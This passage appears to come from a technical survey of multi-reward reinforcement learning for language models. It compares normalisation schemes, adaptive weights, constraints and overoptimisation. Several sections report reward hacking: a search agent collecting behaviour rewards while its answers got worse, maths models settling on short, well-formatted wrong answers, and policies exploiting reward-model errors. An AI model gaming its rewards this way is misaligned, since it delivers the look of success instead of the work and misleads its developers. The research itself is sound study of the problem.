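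The variant without division subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It avoids the collapse in the two-response example, since totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) now give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific explanation may be that the rewards have different ranges. If four responses to a prompt are equally correct and only one has the right format, that response gets an advantage of 1.5 with the division and 0.75 without it. If all four have the same format, but two are fully correct and two are fully wrong, the correct ones get 0.87 with the division and 3 without it. Dropping the division cuts the influence of the format reward, relative to the correctness reward, by a factor of about seven. GRPO's division loses information about the size of differences, but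 it also preserves the influence of a small reward on prompts where nothing else varies.

GDPO's advantage is smaller and less consistent in later comparisons. When Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, 2026) trained two models to write database queries, GDPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 and 0.6 points. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, GRPO matched or slightly exceeded GDPO on held-out tool-calling problems with two rewards and with four. With three rewards, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO 0.397, but GRPO's results varied widely between runs. Separate normalisation seems most useful when the rewards have very different ranges, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the translation example.

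### When rewards overlap

Normalising puts rewards on a common scale but leaves any correlation between them. Suppose three normalised rewards have equal weights, and two of them always agree while the third is unrelated. The quality that the first two measure enters the sum twice, so it has twice the influence of the third. The same thing happens to a lesser degree when rewards partly overlap. The covariance between reward k and the sum is

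wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over the other rewards and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between rewards j and k. Every positively correlated reward adds to the influence of reward k.

The whitening method mentioned earlier, WAS-PO, is meant to remove this double counting. Let Σ be the matrix of correlations between the rewards. Multiplying the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2) gives uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. An ordinary sum of the normalised rewards with weights w gives these components effective weights of Σ^(1/2)w. For example, if two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the effective weights are 1.11 and 0.79, so the chosen ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 1.4 to 1.

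WAS-PO applies the chosen weights to the uncorrelated components instead. In the example, this is the same as giving the original normalised rewards weights of 0.99 and 0.20. The second reward loses more than half its weight because the first already carries much of what it measures. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the second weight reaches zero, and above that it turns negative. In general, for weights a > b, WAS-PO reverses the lighter reward when

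ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

Equal weights never change sign. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight turns negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the normalised rewards become 2.94 and −2.01.

This happened in the maths experiment described earlier. The format reward required the answer to be correct and properly presented, so it nearly duplicated the accuracy reward. Under WAS-PO, a correct answer in the wrong format earned the largest advantage. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86. The paper warns that the reward with the smaller weight could be a safety reward, and advises against whitening a safety reward unless its effective weight can't go below zero.

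On tool calling, WAS-PO's weighted training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, and it was higher in all ten paired runs. With two rewards, it was slightly lower than GDPO's. The gains with three and four rewards did not carry over to new problems. With three rewards, held-out accuracy was 0.438 for WAS-PO and 0.446 for GDPO, which isn't a significant difference. With four rewards, it was 0.486 for WAS-PO and 0.516 for GDPO, although only two runs per method had held-out scores.

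These experiments don't isolate the effect of whitening, because WAS-PO also normalises rewards across the batch instead of for each prompt. The rewards were also unusual because the experimenters set the format, length and structure rewards to zero whenever accuracy wasn't positive, which caused most of their correlation. At the average correlations in the three-reward runs, whitening gave the length reward a weight of −0.15.

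Whether correlated rewards need correcting depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If a weight of 0.3 on length means a point of length reward is worth 0.3 points of accuracy, the plain weighted sum expresses that, however strongly the two correlate. Whitening makes sense only if the weight should apply to the part of the length reward that is uncorrelated with accuracy. When two rewards are near-duplicates, merging them into one avoids double counting without risking a reversal.

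*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) accounts for correlation between rewards without changing their weights. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the total reward, grows when rewards rise and fall together. This shrinks the advantages, but a reward with a large range can outweigh the effect. CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator and divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. This changes how strongly each prompt contributes but leaves the relative advantages within a prompt exactly as they are in GRPO.

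With seven weighted rewards for code, CorrGRPO's average pass rate was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's on four models, and it beat GDPO on all four. It also improved tool calling on three models, which is a little surprising because CorrGRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, and neither did the variant that scored 0% on format. But Hu and colleagues used larger models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the tool-calling gains on the training dataset's own test set amount to only one to three examples.

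### Giving each reward its own tokens

All the methods so far give every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model writes a database query in the required format but selects the wrong column. The format reward reinforces the whole response, including the wrong column, and the correctness reward discourages the whole response, including the correct formatting. These errors average out over many responses, because tokens that make no difference to a reward receive credit about as often as blame. In any one batch, though, they add noise, which increases with the number of rewards.

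Zhai and colleagues reduce it by finding the tokens that matter for each reward. Their method, MRTPO, uses the information behind each check, such as the required format, the error message from running a query, or a reference answer. After the model produces a response, MRTPO feeds that response back through the model twice, first with the information for all the rewards in the prompt, then with the information for one reward left out. At each token, the method measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between the two passes. A large difference suggests that the token matters for the omitted reward.

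If qₜ is this difference at token t and q̄ is its average over the response, the reward's advantage at that token is multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 qₜ/q̄.

These factors average 1, so they change how each reward's influence is distributed across the response's tokens without changing its total. In a 100-token response, if five tokens have ten times the average difference, each gets a factor of 5.5, and together they receive 27.5% of the reward's advantage instead of 5%. MRTPO then adds the advantages from all the rewards at each token.

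The measured differences tend to be concentrated on relevant tokens. When an instruction required a response to end with a particular phrase, that phrase made up about 4% of the tokens but accounted for about 40% of the total difference. On database queries, shuffling the factors among a response's tokens removed the whole gain over GDPO, so their placement matters. Using one shared set of factors for all the rewards gave 72.6% average accuracy, compared with 71.6% for GDPO and 73.2% for the full method.

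The largest final gains came on tasks with many rewards. On IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that weren't in the training data, MRTPO beat GDPO by 2.4 and 3.2 points on two models trained with five to thirteen constraints per prompt. On tool calling, which had only two rewards, MRTPO finished close to GDPO but learned the format much sooner. After ten steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO. Training steps took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO.

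MRTPO requires the basis for each reward to be something that can be written as text and that affects the model's predictions. That excludes response length, and Zhai and colleagues did not test rewards from learned models or AI judges, which are common for helpfulness and safety. The method also can't resolve a conflict between rewards over the same tokens. If one reward favours including a sentence and another favours leaving it out, both advantages will apply to that sentence.

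### Normalised rewards against a KL penalty

Standard GRPO normalises the rewards but not the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that with large groups, the reward side of the objective becomes the expected reward divided by σ, the standard deviation of the total reward under the current policy. For a given σ, training therefore maximises

E[R]/σ − β × penalty,

which has the same optimum as E[R] − βσ × penalty. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change. With raw rewards, the same change would make the penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards. Dropping the division, as some versions of GRPO do, brings back this dependence on scale.

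The division also changes the effect of adding rewards at a fixed β. If three uncorrelated rewards have the same standard deviation, their sum has a standard deviation √3 times as large. Without the division, each reward keeps its full influence, so their combined influence grows relative to the penalty. GRPO divides by the larger standard deviation, which holds the combined influence steady but leaves each reward with 58% of the influence it would have alone. GDPO's batch step has a similar effect, but it fixes the scale over the whole batch, so the scale can still differ between prompts.

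Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the penalty's strength relative to the reward change with σ, even when the penalty coefficient β is fixed. If a policy earns a binary reward half the time, σ is 0.5. Once it succeeds 99% of the time, σ is about 0.1, and the penalty is only a fifth as strong relative to a point of reward. The policy can therefore move further from the reference model for small remaining gains than it could with the same β and raw rewards.

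Changing the normalisation can also accidentally change the effective strength of the KL penalty. For two uncorrelated rewards that each have a standard deviation of 0.5, GRPO divides by 0.71 and CorrGRPO by 1.41. CorrGRPO's advantages are therefore half as large, so the same KL coefficient β restrains the policy twice as strongly relative to the rewards.

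## Why weights often fail to set priorities

In several experiments, large changes in weight had almost no effect, or the wrong one, even when the rewards were on the same scale. A developer who cares more about accuracy than brevity would normally give accuracy the larger weight. This relies on sense (c), that changing a weight predictably shifts the balance between objectives.

### A weight sweep with little effect

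Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition maths with two rewards. One gave 1 point for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four weights for the length reward. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the token limit.

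| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length weight changed the share of overlong responses by less than one percentage point. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 even reduced that share slightly under both methods. The first clear change came at 0.25, and even there fewer than 5% of responses were over the limit. Accuracy tended to rise as the length weight fell, by 3.1 points under GRPO and 1.6 under GDPO, but these differences are small for a test of 30 problems.

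Weights can also backfire. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to write process models, structured descriptions of workflows. A 3:1:1 weighting meant to favour one aspect of quality partly steered a Qwen model but failed completely on a Llama model, and it seemed to destabilise training. The generated process models became simpler even when the weights favoured the opposite.

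### Why halving the weight changed so little

Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns the easier reward first, whatever its weight. A model can earn the length reward on any problem by stopping sooner, but it has to solve the problem to earn the correctness reward. When they trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward almost reached its maximum in about the first 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

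The order of learning explains the early dip, but a model could still rebalance later in the run. A simple calculation suggests why it mostly didn't. Suppose the model can answer a problem within the limit, with probability p_S of being correct, or go over the limit, with probability p_L. With length weight w, the short answer earns p_S + w on average and the long one earns p_L. Ignoring the KL penalty, which was tiny in these runs, the long answer is better only if

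p_L − p_S > w.

At w = 1, this can never happen. At w = 0.5, the extra length must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at w = 0.25 by more than 25. Few problems are likely to meet either condition, because keeping nearly all responses under the limit cost only about 5 points of AIME accuracy under GRPO. On this account the training followed the weights, but the weights didn't express what the developer wanted. A weight of 0.5 sounds like a low priority for brevity, yet it makes brevity worth more than almost any realistic loss of accuracy. (GDPO rescales the rewards, so its thresholds differ from these.)

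GRPO's normalisation adds another problem. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward r varies within the group, and each response's advantage is

(w r − w mean r) / (w std r).

When the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, the length weight cancels, so a weight of 0.01 gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. The weight matters only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

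Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, derive this cancellation for length penalties on wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a brevity bonus for correct answers and tried several weights for a penalty on the length of wrong ones. With a penalty weight of just 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.8% at step 400 to 65.4% at step 800. But in one of two runs with no penalty on wrong answers, it fell from 87.8% to 67.8% over the same steps, so the penalty may not have been the cause. These runs are also harder to interpret because the printed formula has the opposite sign from its description and would favour longer wrong answers.

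The wider comparison is more convincing. All eight runs that continuously penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed, but only one of the other six did. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to advantages that grow without limit as the responses converge on one length. Normalised advantages can't grow this way, because their standard deviation is always 1. Instead, a difference of a few tokens is reinforced as strongly as a large one.

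Cancellation can't fully explain the results of the weight sweep. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so they don't cancel within a group, but its results were almost as insensitive to the weights as GRPO's.

### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

To fix this, Liu and colleagues make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. A response earns the length reward only if it is both correct and within the limit. They repeated the sweep with this rule, again on AIME.

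| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At equal weights, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the original model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original model's 85.6%. Under GRPO, each reduction in the length weight now gave longer responses and higher accuracy, as a developer would expect. Under GDPO, most of the change on AIME came between length weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

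The same calculation shows why this works better. The short answer now earns p_S(1 + w) on average, so the long one is better if

p_L / p_S > 1 + w.

The comparison now depends on the ratio of p_L to p_S. Suppose a hard problem has p_S = 0.1 and p_L = 0.3. Under the original reward, the short answer has the higher expected reward at all four weights, because the 0.2 gain in the chance of success is smaller than the lowest weight. Under the conditional reward, the long answer has the higher expected reward at all four, because it triples the chance of success. On an easy problem with p_S = 0.90 and p_L = 0.95, the short answer has the higher expected reward under both. The conditional reward therefore allows extra length mainly where it makes success much more likely. This fits the results for GDPO at equal weights, where only 1.4% of responses on the easier MATH benchmark were over the length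 limit.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter search agent, which answers questions by looking up documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main part was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the reference. The others rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Each part applied whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could raise its reward by appearing to search carefully. Between steps 500 and 1,000, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward climbed to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off responses and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

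Verma's early evaluations often used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the first drop is uncertain. The fix was to replace the sum by

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B,

where B is the total of the four behavioural parts. The multiplier on B is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because it rises smoothly, nearly correct answers still get some guidance on behaviour. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking. A comparison run without the multiplier survived but did worse, while a run on F1 alone collapsed and made far too many tool calls. The behavioural parts were therefore useful, and the problem was that the agent could collect them without being right.

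Conditional rewards also have drawbacks. A model that almost never succeeds will almost never receive the secondary rewards, so Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning or partial credit first. The multiplier also removes the other penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one.

A conditional reward that keeps rising as responses get shorter can still make them too short. When every response to a problem is correct, the reward again varies only with length, and the weight on length cancels. This may be why a run with no length penalty on wrong answers collapsed in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues' reward has a fixed limit, so it does not favor shortening a response already within 4,000 tokens.

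### A rising total and falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues study a more severe failure in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a reward. In their account, the way rewards are combined can give the model a shortcut even when every reward is valid.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on maths with GRPO and equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the average accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by 0.696, about four times the drop in accuracy. The same change would have raised the total at any accuracy weight below about 4.1, so it would still have been rewarded if that weight had been doubled or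 tripled.

In a weighted sum, only the total matters, not which objectives contribute to it. A brief, well-formatted, wrong answer is therefore a shortcut. It scores 0 for correctness and 1 each for brevity and format, for a total of 2, while a correct answer that is too long and in the wrong format totals only 1.

In this experiment, the format and length rewards also overlapped. The length reward was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped. The format reward required a complete reasoning block followed by a complete answer block. A response that was cut off therefore lost both rewards, so finishing in time effectively counted twice.

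A response that satisfies all three rewards still has the highest total, so the shortcut isn't the optimum. The model can get stuck on it because it stops producing the better responses. Training used groups of eight responses. If every problem had the same success rate, the fall in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 would raise the chance that a group contains no correct response from 9% to 47%, and such a group gives no signal about accuracy. The model can still learn to leave the shortcut, because a single correct response among seven shortcuts gets a large advantage, about 2.5, but correct responses become rarer as the shortcut spreads.

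Under GRPO with equal weights, average accuracy across three maths benchmarks had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5% by the end of training, which fails sense (b). Under GDPO with the same weights, accuracy ended at 52.5%, with format and length scores of about 86. The combination of rewards was therefore not the only cause, and GRPO's normalisation probably accounts for much of the drop in accuracy.

### Weights that respond to progress

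Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. For each reward i, it keeps running estimates of the mean μᵢ, the standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the mean Δᵢ. It then computes three factors:

- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)), where μ̄ is the average of the means.
- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ).

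Softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive and rises with x. Each weight is proportional to SᵢVᵢPᵢ, scaled so that the weights average 1. A reward gets more weight if its mean is low, its scores vary a lot relative to that mean, or it has stopped improving.

For example, suppose all three rewards are pass-or-fail, accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.73, and the other two get 0.14 each. This 20-to-1 ratio is far beyond the range developers usually try, and well above the 4.1 needed to keep the shift between steps 35 and 40 from increasing the combined reward.

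The table gives average scores on the three maths benchmarks. It includes two simpler adaptive rules, from an earlier method called DRBO.

| Weighting on Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed 2:1:1 in favour of accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
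| DRBO, favouring fast improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Three other settings beat equal weights on all three scores, so at least part of the accuracy loss was avoidable interference. AMRP was the only method to finish above the starting model's accuracy, but its format and length scores were about 25 points lower than those of the other trained models. On AIME, only 43% of its responses had the right format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, which often hits the 3,000-token limit before the model can close the required blocks. Under that limit, the choice between AMRP and the better DRBO rule therefore looks like a real trade-off. With the three scores weighted equally, DRBO has the higher average, at 80.7 compared with 66.8.

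This drawback doesn't always appear. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP raised accuracy to 18.6, compared with 15.9 under equal weights, while format and length stayed at about 97. Yuan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, equal weights raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. AMRP raised citations to 77.0 and correctness to 65.3. Rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly improved together anyway, and AMRP added less than a point.

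These are single runs, and a repeat of one suggests how noisy they are. Yuan and colleagues repeated the Qwen maths run with initial weights of 2:1:1 and no other stated preference. AMRP replaces the weights after every update in this setup, so the two runs should differ only in the weights used for the first update, but the repeat reached 57.4 instead of 60.7. Removing any one of the three factors gave scores between 56.3 and 57.1, only slightly below the repeat, so it isn't clear that each factor matters. The progress factor barely changes at the default settings. A batch average 0.1 above the running mean lowers it by less than 4%.

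*SAW* uses a simpler rule, weighting each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the current batch. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, this is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 at a success rate of 10% and 0.33 at 90%. The rule was designed to favour rewards that still distinguish good responses from bad ones, but for pass-or-fail rewards it also favours whichever has the lower success rate.

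In SAW's tool-calling experiment, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, so SAW shifted weight to format. The format reward then rose faster, but overall accuracy improved only slightly. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 33.5% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% on a 3-billion-parameter model. SAW's main advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient-based weighting of Lu, Wang and colleagues more than doubled that time.

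Rules of this kind can also waste effort on an objective the model can hardly meet. A pass-or-fail reward with a success rate of 0.1% has a coefficient of variation of about 32. If it were combined with a reward that has a 50% success rate, SAW would give it 97% of the weight, even if its rare successes were luck or errors by the reward model.

### What happens to a stated priority

SAW and AMRP let a developer multiply the adaptive weights by fixed ones. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also starts from prescribed weights and reduces the influence of objectives the model has already mastered. But the fixed weights then only partly determine the balance, and the adaptive part can easily outweigh them.

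In a direct test by Yuan and colleagues, keeping a 2:1:1 preference for accuracy throughout AMRP training gave scores of 60.2 for accuracy, 69.8 for format and 68.7 for length, compared with 60.7, 70.2 and 69.3 without any stated preference. The preference had no visible effect, perhaps because AMRP already favoured accuracy so heavily.

The adaptive part can also work against the stated priority. Suppose a developer gives safety twice the weight of helpfulness, 99% of responses are safe, and half are helpful. SAW's coefficients are 0.10 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, so even after the safety coefficient is doubled, helpfulness has five times the weight of safety. AMRP gives about the same ratio if neither reward is changing. If half of responses were still helpful, safety would not regain equal weight under SAW until 20% of responses were unsafe. Neither rule accounts for some failures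 mattering more than others, so an objective that the model already meets gets little weight until the model has become noticeably worse at it. Lu and Jiang's covariance-based weights had the opposite tendency, raising the weight on a harmlessness reward that was already almost at its maximum.

Some schemes leave the priorities to the training process. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes customer-service models whose reward weights vary from one example to the next. Rewards for reasoning tend to get more weight when a question involves numbers, and rewards for naturalness tend to get more in open-ended conversations. On average, naturalness and relevance receive relatively high weights. This ranking may suit a shopping assistant, but the developer didn't choose it.

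An adaptive rule can also be built around a particular priority. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. After each step it raises the bonus weight by 2%, or cuts it by 5% if recent accuracy has fallen by 0.02 or more. On MATH-500, average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 2,134, while accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.4%. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell more, from 78.4% to 74.6%. The bonus weight cancels in any group where every response is correct and well formatted, so ACOER can ease the pressure for brevity only on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

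A developer who wants accuracy to come first may do better to specify that order directly. Conditional rewards do this within each response. *CONCUR* (2026) applies a priority order to the scores of every pair of responses in a group, and lexicographic reinforcement learning maximises the rewards in a fixed order. Constrained methods instead set a minimum level for one objective and adjust a multiplier during training to maintain it.

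## Using constraints instead of fixed weights

A developer may know that at most 1% of responses should be harmful without knowing how much weight to give harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Constrained training lets the developer set the limit instead of the weight. The algorithm then maximises one objective, here helpfulness, and adjusts the weight on the other until the model meets the limit.

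### From a threshold to a weight

Let J_R be the policy's average helpfulness reward, minus any KL penalty, and let J_C be its average cost, where a higher cost means more harm. The problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the threshold in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier λ to lower it. If the policy violates the threshold, J_C − d is positive, and a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes, so no violating policy can be a solution. If the policy is safer than the threshold requires, L is lowest at λ = 0 and the constraint has no effect. For any fixed λ, the term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy simply trains on R − λC. This is a weighted sum, and the multiplier is the weight on safety. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C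 − d), so gradient descent gives

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a helpful but harmful response, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or with a refusal, which scores 0 on both. J_C is then the share of harmful responses, and the developer sets its threshold at 10%. If λ is 1 and half the responses are harmful, the violation is 0.4. With α = 0.5, the update raises λ by 0.2 to 1.2. The harmful response's total score falls from 0 to −0.2, so training starts to make it less likely.

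A fixed weight would be hard to choose here because the share of harmful responses changes sharply with λ. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives 88% harmful responses at λ = 0.8, 50% at λ = 1, 10% at λ = 1.22 and 1.2% at λ = 1.44. The constrained method finds 1.22 by itself. The final multiplier also measures how much the constraint limits J_R. Loosening the threshold by one percentage point would raise the best achievable J_R by about 0.012.

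A fixed weight of 1.22 has the same optimum, so a constraint mostly changes how the developer specifies a trade-off, not which trade-offs are available. The exception is where the front is flat. In the earlier example of two actions scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), no linear weights can single out a policy that takes the first action 70% of the time, but maximising the second reward while keeping the first at 0.38 or more can.

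### Oscillation and impossible thresholds

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it is at its highest just as the policy first meets the threshold. The same example shows the effect if there is no KL penalty and each update changes the log-odds of the harmful response by that response's total score, 1 − λ. Starting from λ = 1 and 50% harmful responses, the harmful share falls below 10% after five updates. By then λ has reached 1.61, so the share keeps falling, to about 0.1% after 19 updates. Meanwhile λ declines, eventually to 0.39, and after 39 updates half the responses are harmful again. The harmful share averages almost exactly 10% over the whole cycle, although it is rarely close to that level.

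Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that alternating updates to the policy and the Lagrange multiplier guarantee convergence only for the average policy and the average multiplier, and only under certain conditions. They show a training run in which the multipliers and rewards both swing widely, and warn that averaging several runs can hide such swings. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also lists unstable oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as common faults of Lagrangian methods. A KL penalty damps the swings. Moskovitz and colleagues also limited the size of the multipliers and used little momentum in updating them, so that they would fall promptly once the policy met its thresholds.

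Under GRPO, raising the multiplier may have no effect on the policy, because the multiplier can cancel during normalisation, as the length weight did in the previous section. Applying the multiplier after normalisation avoids this. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares that approach with applying it before.

Some thresholds are impossible to meet. If the model in the example could never get below 15% harmful responses, every update would add at least 0.025 to λ, which would grow indefinitely. Helpfulness would keep its weight of 1, but its share of the total weight would shrink towards zero, and training would give up any amount of helpfulness for a tiny gain in safety. If two thresholds are incompatible, both multipliers grow and the main objective's share shrinks in a similar way. Moskovitz and colleagues found that a search over thresholds could waste most of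 a run on targets the model couldn't reach, so they allowed each setting at most an eighth of the training steps.

Another remedy is to let the algorithm loosen a threshold but add a penalty for doing so. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) shows that the best amount of loosening is the point where loosening slightly more would improve the main objective by as much as it would increase the penalty. If the penalty for loosening by u is (c/2)u², for example, the multiplier settles at cu and stays finite. The developer then has to choose c, which is much like choosing a weight.

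### When a higher reward stops helping

Thresholds are also useful when the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Past some score, a policy can raise the reward further only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and its responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for single reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they trained a policy against one of these models, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

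d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

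A fixed weight gives each extra point of reward the same value, even when the reward is useful only up to a certain score. With a threshold, the multiplier can fall to zero once the reward reaches its target. Stopping the whole run early is a cruder solution, and with several rewards there may be no good time to stop, since each can peak at a different moment.

Combining rewards can also change the scores at which true quality peaks. Suppose two rewards with scores x and y both favour wordy responses, and true quality is x + y − (x² + y² + xy)/2. If y stays at 0, quality peaks at x = 1. If both scores rise together, it peaks when each is only 2/3, because the xy term lowers quality further when both rewards encourage wordiness. A developer who found the best stopping point for each reward separately would raise both scores too far when combining them.

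Moskovitz and colleagues were the first to study overoptimisation in combined reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched the line a person had written. The other checked whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. For the "true" score they averaged six automatic measures of wording and diversity. They chose these measures because optimising the two rewards too far would lower them, and did not intend the score to model human preferences.

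They first trained on each reward alone, with five random seeds, and the evaluation score rose and then fell in both cases. They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards together. The surface peaked at different reward values than the separate runs did, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because they didn't vary the correlation, the surface is a tenth-degree polynomial, and no run had reached its highest point. However, training to the joint targets gave better results than training to the separate ones, which supports choosing the targets jointly.

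The two best methods, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, kept the policy as close as possible to the initial model while requiring each reward to reach its target, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. μ-PPO treated these targets as minimums. ξ-PPO required the rewards to equal them, so its multipliers could turn negative and push a reward back down. Both methods beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten preliminary runs to choose those weights, as many as they used to find the targets. ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO, perhaps because the intent reward rose past its target under μ-PPO. ξ-PPO also held up better than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. A method that maximised the weighted rewards subject to upper limits did worse, and the large oscillations appeared in one of its runs.

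The targets had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score. Setting them 10% too high made training ignore the distance from the initial model and overoptimise both rewards. To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the targets during a single run, based on occasional measurements of the evaluation score. This performed well and took 256,000 training steps, whereas ξ-PPO and its preliminary runs took about 1.4 million. However, there were only two rewards and a small range of reachable targets, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good answer.

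Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that the constrained method, which uses a target score to limit overoptimisation, stays too close to the initial model because it doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. In their experiments, a reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses resembled its training data, but on only 58.1% when they didn't. Their method penalises only tokens that the training data doesn't support, so the policy can move further where the reward model is accurate.

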